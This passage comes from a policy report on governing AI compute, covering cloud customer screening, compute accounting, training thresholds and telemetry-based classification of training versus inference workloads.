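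The House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 30 June, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. The bill could help a provider that already suspects a customer, but it would not require providers to look for suspicious customers, which costs money and may lose them business.

### How Shenzhen University rented restricted chips

In August 2024 Reuters reported that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account obtained through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. The account gave the university access to servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which American companies could not sell to China without a licence. Reporters found the purchase in a public procurement document.

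The arrangement did not break the export rules of the time. It is still a good test of screening, because the university was open about the purchase and Amazon's direct customer was another company.

| Step | What Amazon could have learned | What a reseller or shell company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions check | Whether Yunda was on a list | Put an unlisted name on the account |
| Identity | That Yunda was a Chinese company | Stand between the provider and the real user |
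| Beneficial owner | Who owned Yunda | Use front men, or divide ownership into stakes below 25% |
| Risk rating | That the customer had links to China | Register in a country that raises no concern |
| Enhanced checks | That Yunda was buying for the university | Give a false purpose or leave out a customer |
| Records | Who had opened the account and how they paid | Keep the real user's details abroad, or not at all |
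| Reports to government | Nothing to report about a large training run | Divide the work among several accounts |
| Renewal | Whether Yunda's owners had changed | Take on new users without changing owners |

The most useful step would have been to ask Yunda whom it was buying for. Checking beneficial owners would not have answered this, because that check identifies a reseller's owners, and a customer such as a university can use every chip on the reseller's account without owning a share in the company.

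Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal, Yunda, as a foreign reseller, would have had to verify the university's identity and keep a record of it. Amazon would have had to make sure that Yunda ran such a programme, give Commerce a copy on request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that Yunda had failed to fix serious problems. But Amazon would have had to collect only a description of Yunda's procedures, not a list of the customers it had verified, so the university's name would have stayed in Yunda's files. An American investigator would have needed a reason to ask Yunda for the name and would have had to rely on Yunda to answer honestly.

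Even if Amazon had known the name, the proposal would not automatically have stopped the sale. KYC identifies a provider's customers, but a separate rule is needed to define which ones the provider must refuse.

Egan and Heim's scheme would have missed the account. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, about 1,800 times what the university spent. Their checks include asking about sublessors, the customers to whom a renter passes on its compute, but only above the threshold. A government looking only for leading models can reasonably ignore a $28,000 account, which could not produce one. But if it wants to keep Chinese institutions from using restricted chips, it cannot ignore small accounts, because many of them may together support a good deal of research.

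A shell company can be harder to deal with than a reseller. Yunda openly bought cloud services for others, whereas a shell company might claim to be the user. Under the 2024 proposal, a shell company's best disguise would have been as an American firm, because the verification rules did not apply to companies registered in the United States whose beneficial owners also appeared to be American. Providers would have had to use "reasonable due diligence" to check such claims, but a front man with genuine American papers might well have passed.

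Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators could make their own inquiries and spot checks, because so few customers rent enough compute to train a leading model. Such checks seem practical for a few dozen very large customers, but not for every $28,000 account.

### Costs and small providers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposal would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide because Commerce did not know how many companies resold cloud services. Its low estimate assumed 25 affected providers. The high one added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although Commerce thought that most of them did not resell cloud services. This works out to about $11,000 per firm in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one. Commerce expected the average company to need 274 hours to set up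 its programme, 91 hours a year to update and certify it, and about 20 minutes to check and record each customer.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, more than 200 times Commerce's high figure. They expect a compute scheme to stay cheap because it would affect only a few customers of large providers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Those customers would already have most of the required documents, since their banks ask for them. This reasoning works for a scheme with a very high threshold, but not for a rule that covers every foreign customer.

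The cost is also easier to justify if the checks work. Commerce received 21 responses when it first asked for views in 2021. Some respondents argued that malicious customers could evade identity checks, and others warned that restrictions on particular foreign customers would drive business to providers in other countries. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, pressed the first point in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It argued that before adopting rules that could harm cloud commerce, the government should explain in detail how they would stop malicious users from China and elsewhere. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include global cloud companies, acknowledged the proposal's security aims.

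Commerce lacked the data to estimate how much harm the proposal would prevent, so it relied on the argument that cyberattacks are costly enough to justify the expense. Screening can deter careless customers and leave a record when someone lies, which makes it useful even if some determined customers get through. But those benefits are more modest than keeping foreign adversaries off American servers, and they may not justify the same cost.

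The burden is heavier for small providers in proportion to their revenue. About 99% of the telecommunications resellers in Commerce's high estimate had 500 or fewer employees. The proposal let each company match its checks to its size and risks, and a reseller could adopt the programme of the provider whose services it sold. Commerce considered exempting small companies but decided against it because malicious customers could then use them.

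Egan and Heim's high threshold would exempt most small providers in practice, since these providers do not have enough chips to train a leading model. For the same reason, a customer planning a very large training run could gain little from the exemption. But an exempt provider could fill an order like Shenzhen University's, which requires only a few servers.

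## Measuring how much compute a customer uses

Once a provider knows who a customer is, it can work out how much compute the customer has used. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The basic sum is short:

compute used = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

A chip's peak speed is the speed it would reach if it never had to wait. Chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips, and utilisation is the share of the peak that they reach. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. A customer that runs 1,000 of them for 30 days at 40% utilisation uses about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The provider can compare that figure with a legal threshold without knowing anything about the customer's model.

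### Bills and measurements

The provider can get everything in the formula except utilisation from its billing records. These give rental times to the second or hour for on-demand servers and to the day or month for reserved ones. If the provider assumes a typical utilisation, it gets what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget, an estimate of how much computation the customer could have done with the chips. An empirical budget is based on measurements of what the chips did.

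Customers can hardly falsify the billing data, because they cannot use chips without renting them. But a customer that reserves 5,000 chips and leaves half idle has the same theoretical compute budget as one that uses them all.

Providers can measure actual use in several ways. AI chips contain performance counters that record, for example, the number of instructions executed, though the provider may need the manufacturer's software to read them. The provider can also estimate use from the flow of data in and out of a chip's memory. If it has no software access to a server, it can measure how much power the server draws. A working server draws much more power than an idle one, but power is not proportional to the number of operations, so the provider would have to calibrate its estimate for each type of chip. Traffic between servers shows which of them are working on the same job, and traffic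 in and out of the cluster can show whether the job also uses machines elsewhere.

A customer can distort some of these measurements by altering its software, though this would probably make the software slower. Distorting all of them consistently would be harder. For example, if the counters recorded little activity while the servers drew nearly full power, the provider would have a reason to ask questions.

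Both budgets cover everything the customer did with the chips, possibly across several jobs. The customer's total is therefore an upper bound on the compute used by any single training run on those chips. Even with only one run, the counters include work that added nothing to the model, such as steps repeated after a crash.

Compute accounting is better at ruling customers out than at identifying the ones that warrant scrutiny. A provider can ignore a customer whose total compute use is far below the threshold, unless it has reason to think the customer also rents compute from other providers. If the total is above the threshold, the provider still has to find out what the customer was running.

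### How many chips make 10²⁶ FLOP

Heim and colleagues estimated how many H100s a customer would need to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, in 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 34% utilisation. With the 16-bit peak, the formula gives:

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 38,000 chips

Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000, in a footnote that gives no working. Their figure would be right if an H100's peak were about 630 trillion operations per second, which is well below the real one. It would also be roughly right for a run of 60 days, which needs 57,000 chips. The second explanation seems likelier, since Heim and Egan had assumed 60 days in their 2023 estimate of 48,000 chips. (That estimate implies a utilisation of about 41%.)

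A provider that scrutinized only customers with at least 60,000 chips would overlook one with 40,000, which could cross the compute threshold in 86 days.

Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. The customer needs only 26,000 chips at 50% utilisation, and would need 13,000 at 100%, which no real training run reaches. A theoretical budget is an upper bound only if the provider assumes 100% utilisation and the customer trains in 16-bit. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so a customer that could train entirely in 8-bit might in principle need only 6,500 chips.

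A provider that wanted to be certain would therefore have to examine customers with as few as a sixth of the chips in the realistic calculation. It could reasonably start with all of these customers, then measure the utilisation of those whose compute budgets are near the threshold. This should not be much work, because few customers rent thousands of H100s for three months.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

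The remote-access rule of November 2026 uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it has a TPP of 15,832. Its TPP is the same in 8-bit because it performs twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long.

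American export rules also apply TPP to single chips. The January 2026 rule on sales of the H200 to China, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips that score below 21,000. The November rule's limit of 12 million applies to the combined score of all the chips that a data centre makes available to restricted companies:

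12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. No developer would spend ten years on a training run, because the chips and the model would be obsolete long before it finished. A restricted company that stays below the limit therefore cannot train one of the largest models at that data centre.

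The 758 chips could also run the last stage of the Shenzhen institute's retraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, estimated earlier at 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, in about a minute if they could divide the work evenly. If they served that model to users instead, they could generate about 765,000 tokens per second, enough for some 15,000 conversations at 50 tokens per second each. This assumes 10% utilisation, set low because inference often leaves chips waiting for memory.

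In its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to keep restricted companies from getting enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The limit is a serious obstacle to large-scale training. For running models, it mainly restricts how many users or automated agents a company can serve from one place.

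According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning facilities networked to share resources and balance work as one system. A restricted company therefore cannot get around the limit simply by splitting its work between two linked buildings.

It is less clear whether a data centre should count the compute it provides to several restricted customers together or separately. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to compute provided to "companies", whereas the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), refers to "an entity". A data centre that rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies is over the limit if their chips are counted together, but well under it if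 they are counted separately. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on both the threshold and how compute is added up before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

### Totals and capacity

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP limits the total amount of computation, while one of 12 million TPP limits capacity, the rate at which a customer can compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so capacity corresponds to the car's top speed.

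Governments have used both kinds. The table converts the main thresholds into H100s, with totals spread over 90 days at 34% utilisation.

| Law | Threshold | Kind | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025), training runs | 10²⁶ FLOP | Total | 38,000 for 90 days |
| Executive Order 14110, computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | Capacity | 101,000 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Total | 3,800 for 90 days |
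| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Total | 38,000 for 90 days |
| US remote-access rule (2026) | 12 million TPP | Capacity | 758 |

The thresholds trigger different duties. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has to assess and reduce that risk. California's law uses its threshold to define "frontier" models, whose developers have safety and reporting duties. The remote-access rule concerns licences for chips.

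The two thresholds in the executive order did not match well. A cluster of 38,000 H100s could complete a reportable training run in 90 days, but its owner would not have had to report the cluster because its capacity, 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, is below the capacity threshold. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that this threshold would leave out some clusters able to train leading models, but thought it would still help the government find the companies it needed to deal with. The order also counted only clusters with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, which is sensible because a large number of chips is much less useful for training if they are poorly connected.

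A pure capacity limit doesn't account for how long a customer uses the hardware. Suppose one customer rents 1,000 H100s for a day and another rents 700 for a year. Only the first would exceed a limit of 12 million TPP, although the second gets about 256 times as much compute. A customer can therefore use a great deal of compute over time while staying under the limit, and one that needs a short burst of computing power may exceed it without training anything significant.

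A limit on totals handles this pair correctly but has other weaknesses. The provider learns that a customer has crossed the limit only when most of the work is done, unless it has set warnings at lower levels. Harmless use also counts towards the total. A web service that keeps 1,000 H100s busy at 40% utilisation passes 10²⁵ FLOP in under ten months, even if it never trains a model. And a customer that splits a run between two providers may stay below the limit at both.

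Because of this last weakness, Heim and colleagues want providers to record both numbers. If a customer rents 38,000 H100s for 30 days and then leaves, it has used only a third of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the provider can see that the customer was computing fast enough to cross the threshold in three months, and can ask where it went next.

Capacity also has the advantage of being known before any computing takes place. An exporter that needs a licence has to apply before it ships the chips, when there is no total compute use to measure, but it can count the chips and ask the data centre whom they are for. A total is more useful to a regulator checking a developer's report after a training run.

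Neither kind of limit shows what the customer is doing. Stan reported that the remote-access rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. A data centre that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer runs, and it cannot learn that by counting chips.

### Do compute thresholds still make sense?

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, describes a dilemma in setting compute thresholds. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies each year, including small ones. Raising the threshold would spare them, but developers also learn to get the same abilities from less compute, so a higher threshold could miss models with those abilities. The newsletter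 says that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had 1.8 trillion parameters, and that eighteen months later models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

Comparing parameter counts exaggerates how much compute a smaller model saves, because developers train small models on a great deal of text. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the number Meta used for its Llama 3 models, takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 14 times below the European threshold and 140 times below the Californian one. About 275 H100s could do this training in 90 days, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many ordinary businesses.

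Pistillo and colleagues accept that better algorithms will make any fixed threshold less reliable. They recommend treating the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and giving regulators a way to update it. A filter only has to pick out the models that deserve testing, which can then show whether they are dangerous. Heim and colleagues add that new abilities are likely to appear first in models that take a lot of compute. Companies with the largest clusters can use better algorithms too, so their models may stay ahead even as everyone else's improve.

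On this view, the threshold worked if it identified GPT-4, because governments then had 18 months to find out what such a model could do and to prepare before small models matched it. That seems right, but the benefit is only a warning. If GPT-4 had turned out to be dangerous, the threshold would not have stopped anyone from training those small models.

A second objection concerns reasoning models. In 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 models to work through a problem before answering, and they did better when given more time to do so. Hyperdimensional judged that neither of the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, would have been a covered model under SB 1047, although the bill was meant to cover the next generation of leading models.

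Lawmakers can count the compute used for reinforcement learning toward the total. California's 2025 law does so explicitly, and the AI Act's recitals count all compute meant to improve a model before release, including compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Compute providers hardly face the problem of whether to count reinforcement learning, because their meters record work on the chips regardless of what the customer calls it.

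Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on which stages of training are counted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the European threshold, so counting even a modest amount of reinforcement learning would put the model over it. But the estimate is uncertain by more than 3%, and a regulator would need DeepSeek's own records to determine whether the model exceeds it.

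The time a model spends thinking is harder to deal with because it is inference and adds nothing to the training total. A user can make a finished model more capable by paying for longer answers, and no change to a training threshold fixes this. A capacity limit does apply to inference. Heim and colleagues suggest that inference compute could indicate risk, since it reflects how many copies of a model are running and how fast, although a popular, harmless chatbot also runs in many copies.

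Governments have tried several ways to keep thresholds current. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose one. The final version of SB 1047 covered a new model only if training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute cost more than $100 million. As compute became cheaper, $100 million would buy more of it, so the effective threshold would rise without a new law.

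The price test would have made no difference at first. In 2023, Heim and Egan estimated that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $350 million, or about $5 per H100 hour. On their assumptions, the test would begin to raise the threshold only once the price fell below about $1.45 an hour. From then on, it would spare small companies but worsen the problem of better algorithms, because the threshold would rise while the compute needed for a given ability fell. Cheaper compute is a reason to raise a threshold and better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so no automatic formula can replace a regular decision about which matters more.

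Capacity limits also become outdated. If a new chip scores twice as high as an H100, 379 of them reach 12 million TPP. As chips improve, the remote-access rule will cover installations with fewer and fewer chips unless the bureau raises its limit.

Hyperdimensional accepts that compute thresholds are a reasonable way to pick out the models that the four largest AI companies will train over the next couple of years, but criticizes their use in laws meant to last longer. Testing a model's abilities directly would be a better guide to danger, but it can't be done until the model has been trained. Pistillo and colleagues point out that compute can be estimated before training and checked afterwards. A compute provider also has few other measures to choose from, because it normally sees neither the model nor its test results.

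Other signs of risk could make a threshold more precise, and Heim and colleagues suggest using the type of training data. Executive Order 14110 set a much lower reporting threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A developer knows whether its model is trained mainly on such data, but a provider would see only a customer renting about 38 H100s for three months, and could not tell it from the many others renting that amount for ordinary work.

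## Inferring what the compute is used for

A customer that keeps 38,000 H100s busy for 90 days may have trained one very large model, trained fifty smaller ones or run a chatbot for the public. The bill looks the same in all three cases, but only the first involves training a model above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. To tell the cases apart, the provider has to infer what kind of job is running without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues call this workload classification.

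The provider would first separate AI from the other work that runs on AI chips, such as scientific simulation, graphics and cryptocurrency mining. Heim and colleagues divide AI work into four stages: design (experiments with model designs and data), training, enhancement (mainly fine-tuning) and deployment (inference). Fine-tuning is hard to tell from pre-training because the chips do the same kinds of calculation in both. The main difference is scale, so a provider would use classification to identify training jobs and compute accounting to measure their size.

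### Why training looks different

Training a large model proceeds in steps. In each step, thousands of chips run a forward pass and then a backward pass on their shares of the data, and exchange results so that every copy of the model gets the same adjustment. Inference has no backward pass or adjustment, and a small group of chips can answer a request without the rest of the cluster. Most of the useful signals about what the compute is used for come from these differences.

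| Level | Signal | Training a large model | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Hardware ordered | Tens of thousands of chips on one fast network | Can run on small, separate groups of chips |
| Cluster | Traffic between servers | Heavy, in regular patterns | Mostly within small groups |
| Cluster | Traffic with the internet | Little during the run | Requests coming in, answers going out |
| Single machine | How busy the chips are | Fairly constant | Varies with demand |
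| Single machine | Weights in memory | Change at every step | Stay fixed |
| Code and data | The program itself | Would settle the question | Would settle the question |

Cloud providers cannot yet observe changes to a model's weights in memory, and they do not normally read customers' code or data. When they rent out "bare metal" servers, on which the customer controls all the software, they also lose most readings from individual machines, but they can still measure power use and network traffic.

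Power draw can help reveal a large training run because chips use more power while calculating than while exchanging results. In such a run, all the chips alternate between the two together, so the whole facility's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Providers can also use numerical precision to distinguish AI from other work, since AI jobs mostly use low-precision numbers, whereas most scientific computing needs higher precision. Chips can count operations at each precision, though Heim and colleagues note that providers rarely collect these counts for individual customers.

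A single signal can make other workloads look like training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested the number of operations a chip performs per byte fetched from memory, which is often high in training. Of 286 set-ups that involved no training, 101 fell within the range for training. Many of these were language models reading a prompt. A model processes all the words of a prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units about as busy as training does. It then generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. Rahman and Tajdari therefore based their classifier largely on how the readings change over time.

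### Checking what the customer says

Heim and colleagues propose that the provider first list the clusters it offers that could train a leading model efficiently, and ignore customers who rent anything smaller. The list should be short, because providers tend to specialise in a few types of machine. The provider would then run or simulate known jobs on each type of cluster and record the signals they produce. Companies with similar hardware could pool these recordings. The provider would use the recordings to develop its tests, which may be simple cut-offs or a machine-learning classifier.

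When a customer orders one of the listed clusters, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks what the cluster is for. The provider compares the answer with the classifier's result and investigates if the two differ or the result is inconclusive.

Suppose the customer with 38,000 H100s says it is running a chatbot. The provider would expect a stream of requests from the internet and a load that varies with demand. If the servers instead exchange large amounts of data with one another and send almost nothing outside, the provider has a reason to ask why. The customer may have a good answer. For example, it may now be training several small models instead, and be able to show that none of them comes near the threshold.

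In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, large and small cloud providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already used such data to understand customers' workloads and improve their service.

### The 95% figure

In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that had reached 95% accuracy on data from the Supercloud, a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes the labelled part of this data, which records how busy the processors and memory were and how hot the chips ran for each of 3,430 jobs. The challenge counts its jobs by model architecture, so the 95% seems to measure how well the classifier could tell ten kinds of AI model apart. That task is closer to confirming that a data centre's customer qualifies for the remote-access rule's exemption for recommendation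 systems than to distinguishing training from inference.

The figure may not apply to a commercial cloud. According to *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022), the data came from one cluster with 224 GPU machines, each with two Nvidia V100 chips, which are much older than the H100. Heim and colleagues add that researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, probably with more standardised software and data than real customers use. They also warn that a 5% error rate might be too high when an error results in a report to a regulator.

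### Two tests from 2026

In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated workload classification as ready for use where customers cooperate, but noted that nobody had systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Two research teams ran such tests later that year.

In June, Rahman and Tajdari published results for 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads (one of their tables gives 16). They ran these 1,404 times in total, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second they recorded nine items of telemetry, the hardware's routine measurements of itself, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the jobs. A classifier used 30 seconds of readings at a time to predict whether the chip was training a model. On runs excluded from its own training data, it was correct 98.2%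 of the time. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

The classifier's accuracy also stayed above 99% when Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth. This tests how well it handles new chips more than new software, because many of the same workloads ran on several of the chip models. No test used more than eight chips at once or included a service with many simultaneous users. All the chips were Nvidia's, whereas Google mostly uses its own.

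In September, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reported measurements taken from outside the chip. The researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current when the chip updated the model's weights. The current drops because this step consists mostly of moving data in and out of memory.

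A cloud company needs such a probe less, because its customers control only their own software and cannot easily falsify the machine's readings. The probe matters more when an inspector is checking the company that owns the chips. Google could in principle report false telemetry about its own training runs, and so could a Chinese cloud company that had bought H200s under an American licence. An inspector's own probe would not depend on the companies' honesty, but someone would have to install and guard it.

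The September study tested only a narrow form of inference, in which models read prompts but never wrote answers, although writing answers is much of what a chatbot does. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) later tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings. The version trained to resist disguises wrongly flagged every recording of prompt-reading as training. The original version flagged only 2.4% of these recordings but completely missed one run of hidden training. Kimpson's equipment was set up differently, which may explain some of this, but the classifiers did not maintain their 97% accuracy on another researcher's recordings of the same type of chip.

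### When a customer disguises its training

Both teams also tried to make training look like something else. Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained their classifier after each round. The classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on. A real customer might invent a new disguise, so they also tested the classifier on each family after leaving that family out of its training data. It then detected 92% on average, and more than 90% for 15 of the 20 families. The two families designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier were harder to detect, at 87% and 43%. Training that used several chips together was easier, at 99.6% or more.

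Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways to disguise training. Their classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, even when it had not seen the disguise before. Under the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%. An extra rule that looks for the weight update raised this to at least 98%. They set the rule so that it caused no false alarms on their original recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had held back.

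These disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%. Rahman and Tajdari did not measure the cost of theirs.

A slowdown of that size would matter much more to a customer training a leading model than to one running a short fine-tuning job. Nobody has tested whether it also applies to very large runs, but if it did, a run that would normally cost $350 million would cost between about $490 million and $1.1 billion. Heim and colleagues suggest that, for leading models, efficiency losses might make many disguises too expensive. Disguising a fine-tuning job that takes eight hours on one H100 would add between 3 and 18 hours, which would hardly deter anyone.

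In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied how hard it is to hide a large training run from a power meter for the whole building. They simulated the data centre's power draw and looked for the once-a-second rhythm of training. When runs were not disguised, their method detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a facility that did no large-scale training would still set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. They therefore also combined the evidence from a whole day, which cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per run. They still caught 87% of runs under the most effective disguise they found. In a small experiment on a real chip, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% more computation.

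The meter detects a regular rhythm, whatever causes it. Servers that process large batches of prompts can have a similar rhythm, so an honest company could trigger the meter. Kimpson and colleagues also had no measurements from a real data centre to check their simulation against.

### Looking for anything undeclared

All of these methods depend on knowing what training looks like. Kimpson's study of the H200 tested the opposite approach, in which the monitor is trained only on the customer's declared workloads and flags anything else. The declared workloads were processing prompts, generating answers and idling. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training periods, including those disguised in ways not included in its training data. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds.

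It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. The chip spent less than half an hour generating answers. No alarms occurred during that period, which is too short to show how often a busy server would trigger one. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would come to about 4,300 an hour in a cluster of 38,000 chips, so a provider would have to combine signals from many chips before acting.

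An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. When Kimpson ran harmless non-AI programs that were not on the list, the monitor signaled an alarm 99.8% of the time. Cloud customers ordinarily switch between jobs without telling the provider, so most customers would set off the monitor constantly. The approach suits a customer that has rented a large cluster for one stated purpose and accepts closer supervision as a condition.

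The provider also has to make sure that its sample recordings show the declared work. A bad set of recordings can cause the monitor to miss training without raising any alarms. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings and regularly running known training to check that the monitor detects it.

### Twenty runs among 100,000 jobs

A classifier with a low error rate can still be wrong almost every time it flags a job if the jobs it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 jobs, of which 20 are training runs large enough to report. A classifier that detects 95% of them will find 19. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,980 jobs, it will produce 4,999 false alarms, so only about 0.4% of its flags will be correct.

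If the provider first sets aside every customer with too few chips for a reportable run, 200 large customers remain with one job each, including all 20 reportable runs. The same classifier finds 19 of those runs and wrongly flags 9 of the other 180 jobs, so 68% of its flags are correct. The table also shows the results with the June study's error rates.

| Jobs examined | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
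|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95% | 5% | 19 | 4,999 | 0.4% |
| 200 | 95% | 5% | 19 | 9 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 98.9% | 3.06% | 19.8 | 3,059 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 98.9% | 3.06% | 19.8 | 5.5 | 78% |

Filtering by size helps far more than using the better classifier. A provider with 28 flags can call each customer, but following up on 5,018 would take a large department, and nearly all of the customers questioned would have done nothing reportable.

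Rahman and Tajdari report that 97% of their classifier's flags were correct. This is much higher than in the example because 62% of their runs were training, compared with 0.02% of the example's jobs. Real clouds also run many small training jobs, which a classifier would correctly label as training even though nobody has to report them. This is another reason to apply the size filter first.

The example treats each job as a single decision, but the June study's classifier makes a new one every few seconds. A 90-day job contains 259,200 periods of 30 seconds. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, an innocent job would be flagged almost 8,000 times. The provider could filter out randomly scattered errors by acting only when most periods looked like training. But the errors are more likely to be concentrated in particular kinds of work, such as reading long prompts, and a customer who did that all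 day might be flagged all day.

The filter can also miss a reportable run that a customer divides among several providers.

### Proof without disclosure

Some rules depend on facts that power measurements can't show, such as whether a customer trained its model mainly on biological sequences. Heim and colleagues think confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove such facts without handing over its data.

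Confidential computing uses a protected area inside the processor, called a trusted execution environment. Code and data in this area are hidden even from the company that owns the machine. Nvidia's H100 has one, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel. The hardware can also produce evidence of which program ran there, and the customer decides what else to reveal. A customer can therefore give the cloud provider evidence for a particular claim about its work while keeping the rest hidden.

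A customer might use this to prove that it ran a required safety test and got a certain score, that it did or did not train on a particular dataset, or that a run used a certain amount of compute. The provider or regulator would see only the result. For example, the customer could prove that a model was not trained mainly on biological sequences by running an agreed program that examined the training data inside the protected area and reported only the proportion of such sequences.

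When Heim and colleagues described these uses in 2024, nobody had fully tested them in commercial service, and there was less research on proofs about training than on proofs about finished models. The evidence also depends on the chip's security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. A proof covers only the work the customer chose to run this way, so the provider would still need compute accounting to check that no large amount of computing was left unexplained.

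### Will training and inference stay distinguishable?

The physical difference between training and inference should last as long as developers train models by working backwards through the calculation and updating the weights. Rahman and Tajdari point out that, because of this backward pass, training on a piece of text uses about three times as much energy as running inference on it. A customer can spread that energy use over time but cannot avoid it. However, a provider that doesn't know how much text the customer has processed can't tell from total energy use whether the customer was training a model or running inference on three times as much text.

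Heim and colleagues expect new model designs, training methods and chips to change the patterns that classifiers rely on, so providers would have to keep collecting new examples.

A harder problem is that training now includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, about four in ten operations are forward passes that generate or check text, which are a form of inference. If a developer generates the text on separate chips, a provider that examined only those chips would see what looks like an ordinary language model answering questions, though with little traffic from the public.

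One response is to limit what the hardware can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest closely connecting a group of, say, 128 chips but giving the group only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could then serve a chatbot efficiently, because text could pass through the slow connection, but they could not take part in a large training run, which requires exchanging much more data. They could still be used to generate text for training a model elsewhere.

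The compute used to generate text for training another model can count towards the European AI Act's training compute threshold, so a classifier could correctly label a job as inference even though the law treats it as part of training. The chips do the same work whether a person will read the text or another model will learn from it, so the provider would have to ask the customer how the text would be used.

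## Training spread over several providers or sites

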